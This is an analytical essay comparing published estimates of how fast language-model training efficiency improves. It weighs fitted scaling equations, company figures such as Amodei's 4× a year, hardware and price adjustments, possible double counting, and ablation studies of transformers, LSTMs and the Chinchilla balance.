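In the 2024 equation, the efficiency of a model's methods depends only on its date, so a 2022 model gets the same efficiency whether a leading company or a small university group trained it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can make the estimate much too high or much too low.

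The estimated rate of progress will be too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most data. The equation doesn't account for differences in developers' methods, so it attributes some of their benefit to data and leaves too little improvement to be explained by the passage of time. If developers with better methods use less data instead, the equation underestimates the effect of data and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill thinks either is plausible. Skilled companies often have the best data pipelines, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to pay for more data.

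He simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The equation gave only 16.5% a year when better methods went along with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they went along with less (−0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. The 2024 fit put the exponent for data, β, at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the methods fixed put it at about 0.37. Doubling the data removes 23% of the error due to limited data if β is 0.37, but less than 3% if it is 0.04. The fit also implies that better methods remove about 3.5% of that error each year. To get the same reduction from data alone, a developer would need 2.5 times as much data if β is 0.04, but only 1.1 times as much if it is 0.37. If the fit's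 β is too low, it therefore overstates how much extra data the better methods are worth.

Whitfill tentatively concludes that the study may overstate progress by a factor of nine. The factor applies to the exponential growth rate, so 3× a year would become about 1.13×, the ninth root of 3. Compute needs would then halve in a little under six years instead of eight months.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure speculative and the evidence for it weak in a short summary of the note, *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*. The two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. The general problem of selection bias is harder to dismiss, because companies choose how much compute to spend partly based on how good their methods are. It applies to nearly every estimate made from existing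 models, including the later ones.

In his 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho accepts the criticism and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks the rate is several-fold a year because different methods all give high rates, the companies' statements are consistent with this, and comparisons of individual models also suggest fast progress.

Agreement between the methods is weak evidence because they share the problem Whitfill describes. The companies' statements are not much stronger evidence, since Anthropic's 2.8× came from Epoch AI and Amodei's 4× is a guess. Comparisons of individual models are more useful.

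Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. To turn this into a rate, he looks at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's other non-reasoning models, and estimates how much more compute the same gain would have taken. He gets a rate of algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year.

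Over five years, that compounds to a compute saving of between 32× and about 3,000×. At 1.13× a year the saving would be less than 2×, so GPT-3's methods would have matched gpt-oss-20b with less than twice the compute. That is very hard to believe given the gap in their scores. The long interval between the models also avoids the problem that made the comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4 look absurd. But this is only one pair of models and one exam, and the newer model benefits from post-training and better data, so the comparison is weak evidence about core progress.

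Another way to address the objection is to include the developer as a variable in the equation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. The effect of the release period is the progress that developers share.

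By this measure, reaching a given score took 7.5× less compute in the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025) than in the first (late 2022 to late 2023). The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year, in line with the familiar figure. But all of the gain came between the first period and the middle one. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers, the total gain shrank to about 2.2× and was no longer statistically significant.

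Their figure excludes reasoning models and any advantage specific to a single developer, so total progress was probably faster. Like Scher, they also tracked the least compute needed to reach a low fixed score. That minimum fell 50× among major developers and about 8,000× when they included small ones. A model first reached the score in January 2023, and even spread over the full 26 months from then to the end of the data, these declines average 6× and 63× a year. The same dataset therefore gives rates near the bottom or the top of the published range, depending on whether one measures the average model or the most efficient one.

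Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for slower progress in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this ceiling to earlier models and tested it on later ones. The ceiling held on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematical reasoning. If methods had improved several-fold a year on every kind of task, later models should have exceeded the ceiling more often. Progress at fixed compute may therefore be concentrated in areas such as mathematics, where developers have worked hardest on post-training.

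### A best guess of 10×, and what has followed

In February 2026, Ho's own best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This judgment drew on the other estimates and was meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt the rate of 10× a year. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate methods would have become about a million times more efficient. He finds this hard to reconcile with the designs of the two models, which are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and some from a few inventions that save more compute at larger scales.

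Those scale-dependent innovations are a problem for every estimate here. The fitted equations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual approach to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that measured inputs do not explain. If new methods save compute mainly at large scale, part of the apparent progress over time comes from spending more on compute, and it would stop if compute stopped growing. The paper argues that the standard equation is misspecified for this reason. Estimates based on lines on a graph do not assume equal savings at all scales, but they have too few points to detect the difference.

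Since February 2026, researchers have mostly reused the existing figures. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's page of its work on the subject, lists no study of the overall rate after Ho's article. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60× from Ho's work and Scher's.

In October, Tadepalli also took his rates from the literature when he modeled whether AI research could speed itself up without more computers or people. The result depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on anything else. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

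The one newer measurement is narrower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a response to Ho's article, reports about 1.6× a year with data and model size held constant. This is closer to core progress, so it does not contradict a much higher rate for everything combined. It is similar to the low figures from tests of individual inventions, such as those by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

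The table lists the estimates by method. Intervals are at 95% unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly multiplier | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fitted equations** | | | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90% in the NeurIPS version) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
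| The same, *k* from all models | 38 benchmarks combined | 2.7× or 3.5× | 1.1× to 6.5×, or 2.6× to 4.8× |
| The same, least squares | 38 benchmarks combined | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Length of tasks | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5×, shared progress only | No yearly interval |
| **Lines on a graph** | | | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across lines |
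| Scher, 2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000× across lines |
| **Comparison of two models** | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, in Epoch AI | MMLU | 2× to 5× | None |
| **Overall guesses** | | | |
| Scher, December 2025 | Catch-up progress | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, February 2026, in Epoch AI | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

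## How large is the gap once both sides measure the same thing?

Amodei's 4× a year is only about a third higher than the best-known outside estimate of 3×, and cheaper chips could explain the whole difference. Wider gaps, such as the one between 3× and OpenAI's 40×, come mostly from comparing a rate for prices with a rate for training compute. The one disagreement that remains after these adjustments is over how fast architectures and training recipes improve, leaving aside better data and post-training.

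### Removing cheaper chips

The 3× estimate is measured in arithmetic operations, so chip prices do not affect it. Amodei may have been measuring cost in dollars. Hernandez and Brown observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so dividing a yearly fall in cost by the yearly gain in computation per dollar gives the gain from better methods.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the hardware gain at about 1.3× a year and algorithmic progress at about 3×. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training costs fall 3.9× a year, almost exactly Amodei's figure. In their example, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024 because of better algorithms. If computation also became 1.3× cheaper each year, the cost of training that model would fall about 15-fold over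 those two years.

Amodei's figure should be divided by 1.3 only if it includes hardware, and his essay leaves that unclear. If it does, dividing leaves 3.1×, and the gap disappears. Amodei also uses the 4× to predict what DeepSeek-V3 should have cost, without adding anything for cheaper chips, which is another sign that the figure includes hardware.

If it does not, 4× and 3× measure the same thing, and developers' methods improve somewhat faster than the published estimate. But 4× is well inside that estimate's interval, even the narrower one in the preprint, so the outside data cannot distinguish 3× from 4×. The cost reading fits the essay better, but the choice of reading makes little difference.

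The hardware gain is itself uncertain. The usual 1.3× is a long-run average for leading chips. Epoch AI calculated it from inflation-adjusted launch prices, including a share of the cost of the server around each chip. A newer Epoch AI series tracks the chips that buyers bought each quarter. In that series, performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

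| Hardware gain used | Yearly gain | What is left of 4× |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought from 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06× | 3.8× |
| Chips bought in 2024 compared with 2023 | 1.23× | 3.3× |
| Long-run average for leading chips | 1.3× | 3.1× |
| Chips bought from 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 2.7× |

Amodei wrote in January 2025 and cited the cost decreases of 2023 and 2024, when chips improved slowly. The top two rows therefore fit his figure best, and they leave slightly more than 3×. The neat match at 1.3× is partly luck, although every row is close to the published estimate.

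### Why prices can fall faster than training compute

OpenAI's leaders have quoted price declines of 10× to 40× a year. Those figures could be right even if the compute needed for training falls only 3× a year, because a developer can spend more on training a model to make it cheaper to run. One way is to overtrain a small model, which means training it on so much text that it matches a larger one. This takes more compute than training the larger model, but the small model uses less to answer each question. Distillation from a larger model also improves a small model.

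Tadepalli cites a rule of thumb that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company that makes this trade can sell the same capability for a tenth of the price, even though the model took more compute to train. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins lower the price further.

Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by 40× a year. OpenAI gives the same figure for the price of intelligence in general. The match could be a coincidence, but if OpenAI's figure comes from this result, it describes one level of performance on one test. Epoch AI also cautions that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

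In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower decline. They collected archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and used the lowest available price for each model to work out what each benchmark cost to run. They did this for graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock version of the AIME contest) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), and fitted this equation to each:

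log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost at a given score. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The main results use only models that were cheaper or better than all earlier models.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5.3× a year in science, 11.7× in mathematics and 4.7× in software. The software figure is based on only 13 data points and is compatible with no decline. Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models write, started after the steep price cuts of 2023, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

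They then removed the effects of competition and hardware. Among open-weight models, where competition should hold prices near cost, the decline was 4.6× a year in science and 4.7× in mathematics. Comparing these rates with those for all models suggests that falling margins contributed very little in science but a factor of about 2.5 a year in mathematics, though the comparison is rough. Also adjusting for hardware left a decline of 3.2× a year in science (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× in mathematics (1.4× to 7.9×).

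Gundlach and colleagues made a small error in adjusting for hardware. Their source reports that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which lowers the cost of a fixed amount of computation by 23%, but they lowered it by 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5× and 3.6×, and using the newer hardware gain of 1.49× gives about 3.1×, so "around 3×" holds either way.

The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that set a record for price or score, the hardware-adjusted rate of cost decline in mathematics fell to 1.9× a year. In science it fell to 0.85×, meaning costs rose slightly. The rate also depends on how good the model is, which a single figure of 3× doesn't show. Before any adjustment, the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest range.

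This 3× for inference does not necessarily confirm the 3× for training. Tadepalli says that the two measurements agree, but there is no strong reason to expect equal rates. If developers always chose the model size that minimized training compute, the number of parameters would grow with the square root of training compute. A method that cut training compute 3× would then shrink the model, and the cost of each token, by only √3, or about 1.7×. A 3× fall in inference cost would require a 9× fall in training compute, unless overtraining or distillation accounted for the rest. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the fall in inference cost. If he is right, the two 3× figures match largely by chance.

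### Can a developer count the same gain twice?

Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's 4× contains some double counting. He gives two imagined examples.

In the first, suppose Anthropic is training at 60% FLOP utilization and then doubles its number of chips. The larger cluster spends more time passing data between chips, so utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%, which looks like a 1.5× improvement inside the company. Utilization is now where it started, so training compute has doubled. A forecaster who records 2× for compute and multiplies it by the company's 1.5× for algorithms gets a total gain of 3×, when the true gain is 2×.

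Byrnes's other example involves precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. A new chip can calculate faster with less precise numbers, but models trained that way may be worse. In his scenario, Anthropic's researchers find a way to avoid most of the damage, and training becomes 1.3× cheaper. They might call this algorithmic progress, but an outsider would see that the company had switched to chips with more operations per dollar and count the gain as hardware progress.

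The precision gain can be counted twice only if the outsider's measure of hardware progress already includes it. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no improvement. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that chips' speed at 16-bit precision rose 36% a year and that new number formats brought further gains. A forecaster who uses either Epoch AI's newer series or the 16-bit trend leaves out the benefit of dropping below 16 bits, so a developer who counts that benefit as algorithmic progress would be adding a gain the forecast omits.

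For utilization there are published figures. A commenter on the essay collected them in a reply drafted mostly with Claude:

| Model or system | Year | Chips | FLOP utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | About 6,000 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | About 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | About 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | About 32,000 | 39%, relative to 16-bit speed |

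The commenter was objecting to an earlier version of the essay, which had suggested that engineering of this kind might have saved up to 20×. The utilization figures differ by less than 2×, and even the rise from the lowest to the highest would add only about 1.1× a year. But the figures also support Byrnes's suspicion. Engineers worked hard on utilization throughout this period, and it stayed roughly flat because clusters kept growing. If a company counted each recovery of lost utilization as a compute multiplier, its total would rise every year even though the published figures barely changed.

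Both sides could be reporting honestly, because they may be making different comparisons. An engineer who compares this year's software with last year's on the same chips may see a large speedup. For example, FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main steps, made some training setups about three times as fast. An outsider who compares training runs from one year to the next, on different clusters, sees almost no change.

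If Amodei's 4× included a 1.5× gain each year from recovered utilization, removing it would leave 2.7×, and also removing a 1.3× hardware gain would leave about 2×. But there is no evidence that Anthropic counts this way. Byrnes is guessing from the essay's wording, and he points out that he has never trained a large language model.

### Seven years at 4×

Byrnes has a simpler reason to distrust the figure of 4× a year. Amodei has worked on transformer language models for about seven years, and at that rate the gains would compound to 4⁷, or about 16,000×. Byrnes does not find it believable that better algorithms could have saved that much compute.

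Commenters replied that Amodei had described only the current rate. His wording supports them, because he says progress has probably sped up a lot since the 1.68× estimate. If the yearly rate had climbed steadily from 1.68× to 4× over the seven years, the total would be about 800×, a twentieth of Byrnes's figure. Amodei does call 4× a "historical trend", but the years he mentions are 2023 and 2024, and two years at 4× would multiply to 16×.

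Byrnes doubts that progress has accelerated so much, because he expects that researchers found the easiest improvements first. But far more people are now looking for them. Tadepalli cites growth in OpenAI's staff of about 2.3× a year since late 2022. Byrnes conceded the point about wording but still thinks that Amodei must believe in a total improvement of at least 3,000×. Three of the "very large" 10× discoveries would multiply to 1,000×, before counting any smaller ones.

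But 3,000× over seven years is 3.1× a year, which is close to the published outside rate. At 3× a year, the total is about 2,200×. Anyone who finds Amodei's figure incredible for this reason should find the outside estimate nearly as hard to believe, and Byrnes rejects both. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, has the same doubt about his own guess of 10× a year. The compounding argument is a good reason to doubt that new algorithms alone account for any of these rates, but it isn't evidence that developers exaggerate more than outsiders do.

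OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat now matches its test results for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 over about the same seven years, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes attributes about 6× of that to cheaper hardware, which leaves roughly 100×, or 1.9× a year, for everything else, including better data. This rate is lower than both 3× and 4×. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, and some innovations save more compute in larger models, so progress at the frontier may have been faster.

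### The matched comparisons

Amodei's 4× excludes reinforcement learning for reasoning. The closest thing to a developer's figure for a total that includes post-training is the 8.4× a year implied by Anthropic's 2024 policy. Ho's guess for all training compute, published by Epoch AI, is 10×. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both depend on informal guesses and Anthropic took part of its figure from Epoch AI.

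Outside estimates of catch-up progress are now well above the best-known insider figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16× and an overall guess of 20×, five times Amodei's rate. This is consistent with his figure, because catch-up progress should be faster. No company has published a catch-up rate, but Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in a personal comment on the analysis that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. He thought the new figures were too high and loosely suggested one to one and a half orders of magnitude, or about 10× to 30× a year.

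The largest remaining difference concerns core progress. Amodei's description of compute multipliers mentions architecture changes and more efficient use of hardware, but not data. Taken literally, and with utilization flat, his figure would mean that architectures and training recipes improve by 3× to 4× a year. Outside estimates of core progress are far lower. Byrnes puts it at about 1.3× a year since the transformer arrived. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, imply even less progress from changes that save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Tadepalli calculates that these changes gave about 2.6× in total from 2012 to 2023, or 1.1× a year. Over seven years, 3× a year compounds to more than 300 times as much as 1.3× a year.

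Amodei may have meant to include data. One commenter on Byrnes's essay had assumed that compute multipliers obviously cover it, and Meta listed data curation among the sources of its tenfold saving. If Amodei did include data, most of this difference could disappear too.

| What both sides measure | Developers, per year | Outsiders, per year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, if Amodei's 4× includes hardware | 2.7× to 3.8× after removing hardware | About 3× (Ho and colleagues) | None |
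| Training compute, if Amodei's 4× excludes hardware | 4× | About 3×, interval 1.5× to 64× (Ho and colleagues) | Within the margin of error |
| All training gains, including post-training | 8.4× (Anthropic) | 10× (Ho, in Epoch AI) | None, but the figures are partly shared |
| Price of a fixed capability | 10× (Altman), 40× (OpenAI) | 5× to 10× (Gundlach and colleagues), 9× to 900× (Epoch AI) | None for 10×; 40× holds for some capabilities |
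| Catch-up progress | No company figure; 10× to 30× (Shah, personal view) | 16× to 60×, best guess 20× (Scher) | Outsiders higher |
| Core progress | 3× to 4×, if Amodei left out data | 1.1× to 1.3× (Tadepalli, Byrnes) | Large, unless he included data |

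## Do known inventions add up to the rates being quoted?

Known inventions account for only part of the rates being quoted. Published improvements to model design and training account for a little over 2× a year among the largest models up to 2023, and about 1.6× a year or less among small ones. The best-known outside estimate for those years is about 3× a year, and Amodei's figure for early 2025 is 4×.

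Researchers get these lower totals by listing the known inventions, measuring how much compute each one saves and multiplying the savings. They then compare the product with the overall rate. A large shortfall means either that the list is incomplete or that the overall rate includes something other than new inventions.

The most thorough attempt to answer this question is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised a year later. They tried to explain the 22,000× saving implied by Ho and colleagues' fitted equation.

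### Removing one invention at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove a component to measure its contribution. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute saved on its own |
|---|---|
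| Moving the normalization step, which keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.87× |
| A newer optimizer (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, the simple formula inside each artificial neuron | 1.17× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

The inventions they ablated came to less than 10× combined. From other people's papers, they estimated that the inventions they had not tested added less than another 10×. The largest of these was mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, and they estimated that it saved no more than 2×. Known inventions therefore explained less than 100× for small models, far short of 22,000×.

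Even that may be too high, because savings measured separately can't simply be multiplied together. The researchers also built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Multiplying the four separate savings predicts that the modern version should need 3.55× less compute, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring components separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

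How much the savings overlap is uncertain. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four components together saved 2.7×, which is much closer to 3.55×. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Amodei's compute multipliers. A company will probably overstate its progress if it tests each idea separately and multiplies the results. It avoids most of this error if it instead adds each idea to its current recipe and measures the gain there.

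### A lead that grows with compute

The researchers found the missing savings when they varied the size of the training runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and were the leading design for language before 2017. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM of equal quality (7.9 times in the revised paper). At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times less, according to Epoch AI's account of the original version.

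This makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent a, which determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

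To match a transformer's loss, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio between them therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4.

Most of the other inventions did not behave like this. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and changing the optimizer made little difference to the slope. The only other large change that depended on scale was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using it mainly for a bigger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times more compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the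 two should grow about equally, a balance people now call "Chinchilla" after the model DeepMind trained.

The two rules give similar results up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. The Chinchilla balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3 at 10²² FLOP and 7 at 10²³, according to the paper's formula. Gundlach and colleagues derived the formula from published scaling equations and did not train models to test it.

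Extending all the curves to the largest models of 2023 gives a much bigger total. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930×, or 2.23× a year since 2012. The transformer and the Chinchilla balance together account for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for the remaining factor of 2.6. That means the two changes account for more than 11 of the nearly 13 halvings in the compute needed. In the November 2026 revision, Gundlach and colleagues cut the total to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

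Comparing these totals with 22,000× understates the gap. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000× as the saving from 2012 to 2023, which would be 2.5× a year. But Ho and colleagues got that figure by extending their rate over the nine years from 2014, which makes it about 3× a year. It is fairer to compare annual rates, which are 2.1× or 2.2× for these totals and about 3× for Ho and colleagues. Over a decade, that difference compounds to a factor of roughly 20 to 35.

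### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose developers switch from an old design to a new one, then invent nothing for five years and only increase their training compute, tenfold every 20 months (about 4× a year). At the time of the switch, the new design needs 10 times less compute than the old one. That factor is multiplied by 2.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the rate in the experiments.

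| Months after the switch | Compute used with the new design (FLOP) | Compute the old design would need (FLOP) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10× |
| 20 | 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²² | 25× |
| 40 | 10²² | 6.3 × 10²³ | 63× |
| 60 | 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 156× |

A researcher who compares each new model with the old design will see the lead grow from 10× to 156×. That is a gain of 15.6× in five years, or 1.7× a year, even though nobody invented anything new in that time. The lead stays at 10× if the researcher makes every comparison at 10²⁰ FLOP, and it stops growing if training runs stop growing.

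The choice of reference model can therefore determine the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series has a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers, so it shows no improvement relative to them.

It is less clear how much this affected the 2024 estimate. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the estimate's dataset includes models of many sizes from each period. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a good statistical fit should find no progress. But the effects of compute and time are hard to separate in this data, and the equation cannot represent a curve that became steeper.

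### How far can the curves be extended?

In his article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho is wary of extending the curves so far. He notes that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with 10²³. The LSTM curve has to extend even further, about ten orders of magnitude beyond the data, because an LSTM would need thousands of times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP.

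The revised paper tests how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider.

| Assumption | Total saving by 2023 | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents as fitted | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Gap changed by 25%, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485× to 35,860× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Gap changed by 25%, with nothing else held fixed | 17× to 2.16 million× | 1.3× to 3.8× |

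The middle row is the better guide. The curves in the bottom row no longer match the losses the researchers measured, so most of that range conflicts with their data. In every case, the transformer and the Chinchilla balance account for most of the gain.

Poor tuning of the LSTM is a more serious worry than random error in the fit, which is small. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have rarely tried to scale up LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, a technique that prevents a model from memorizing its training text, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, a drop of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the transformer's entire lead in the smallest runs. If further adjustments helped large LSTMs more than small ones, the true gap would grow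 more slowly than estimated.

Scale dependence also doesn't explain the most recent progress well. Ho, writing in February 2026, points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### What this means for the companies

Because the largest savings appear only in large training runs, frontier developers should see more progress than academics who test the same inventions on small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the first version of the study, in which known inventions save 21,400× at the scale of the largest models in 2025 but 155× at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. A university group and a frontier company could therefore report savings that differ more than 100-fold for the same inventions.

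Scale dependence explains less of Amodei's 4× than of outside estimates. He describes the figure as the combined effect of new discoveries, and a company would normally test a new idea against its current recipe. Both versions would be transformers with a sensible balance of model size and training text, so the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs would cancel out. Scale dependence raises outside estimates that compare new models with old ones. It raises a developer's figure only if the developer also compares against old methods, or keeps finding inventions that work best at large scale.

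Mixture-of-experts may be one of these. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7× with 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20× with only 10²⁰. If 7× is right, the tally is too low by a factor of 3.5, about enough to close the gap between 6,930× and 22,000×. However, some of the better ways of scaling up mixture-of-experts date from after 2023, so they cannot help explain an estimate that ends in that year.

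An invention can also become less useful at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small experiments and failed in large ones. A developer who adds up gains from small tests without confirming them in a full training run will therefore overestimate the total.

The distinction matters most for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. Forethought calculates that if training had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the halving time since 2017 would have been about 13 months instead of about 7, and most of the remaining progress would still have come from the transformer. On that estimate, a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than a rate of 3× a year suggests. But Forethought also argues that if each new scale makes different inventions worthwhile, progress at some future scale could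 be much faster than past experience implies.

### Counting the inventions since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes uses the ablation study to make his own tally of what core methods have added since 2018, leaving out the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

| Source of improvement | Byrnes's allowance |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, including refinements by DeepSeek | 2× to 3× |
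| Four other design changes from the study and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) | Under 1.5× |
| Techniques that the study did not cover | 2× |

The upper figures multiply to 9×, so he estimates a total of "probably <10×", or about 30% a year. His first version said 3× to 5×, and he raised it after readers objected. He admits the last row is a guess, but changing it doesn't affect the yearly rate much. Replacing his 2× with 10× would give 45× in eight years, which is still only 1.6× a year.

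He also left out inventions that let a model work with much longer texts without running out of memory. They may be very valuable, but he could not estimate how much compute they save because they mainly make new uses possible.

The main objection, from the commenter who collected the utilization figures, is that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. The commenter lists fifteen others from recent Chinese models, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credits with about 2× on its own, training a model to predict several tokens at once, and better ways of sharing work among the experts. Three of the fifteen are post-training methods, so they are outside core progress.

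Many small gains could add up to a large one. Forty techniques that each raised efficiency by 9%, with no overlap, would multiply to about 31×, equivalent to two and a half years of progress at 4× a year. The ablations suggest that the gains would overlap, but nobody has tested the full set together.

One of the study's authors agreed that Muon, longer texts and reinforcement learning are important, but replied that the study covers only inventions up to the first half of 2023 because it was meant to explain an estimate that ends there. This answers the charge of carelessness, but the cutoff also limits the study's use as evidence on Amodei's claim about the years after 2023. His 4× may be too high for core methods, but the ablations cannot establish that.

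### What made GPT-2 600 times cheaper?

Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small program for training language models, provides a check that continues into 2026. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that OpenAI needed 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours to train GPT-2, while a model trained with nanochat scores higher than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips (quoted in Willison, 2026).

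Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of saving | Factor | Per year over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
| Better core methods | 5× | 1.3× |
| Faster use of the same chips | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.3× |
| All four | 600× | 2.5× |

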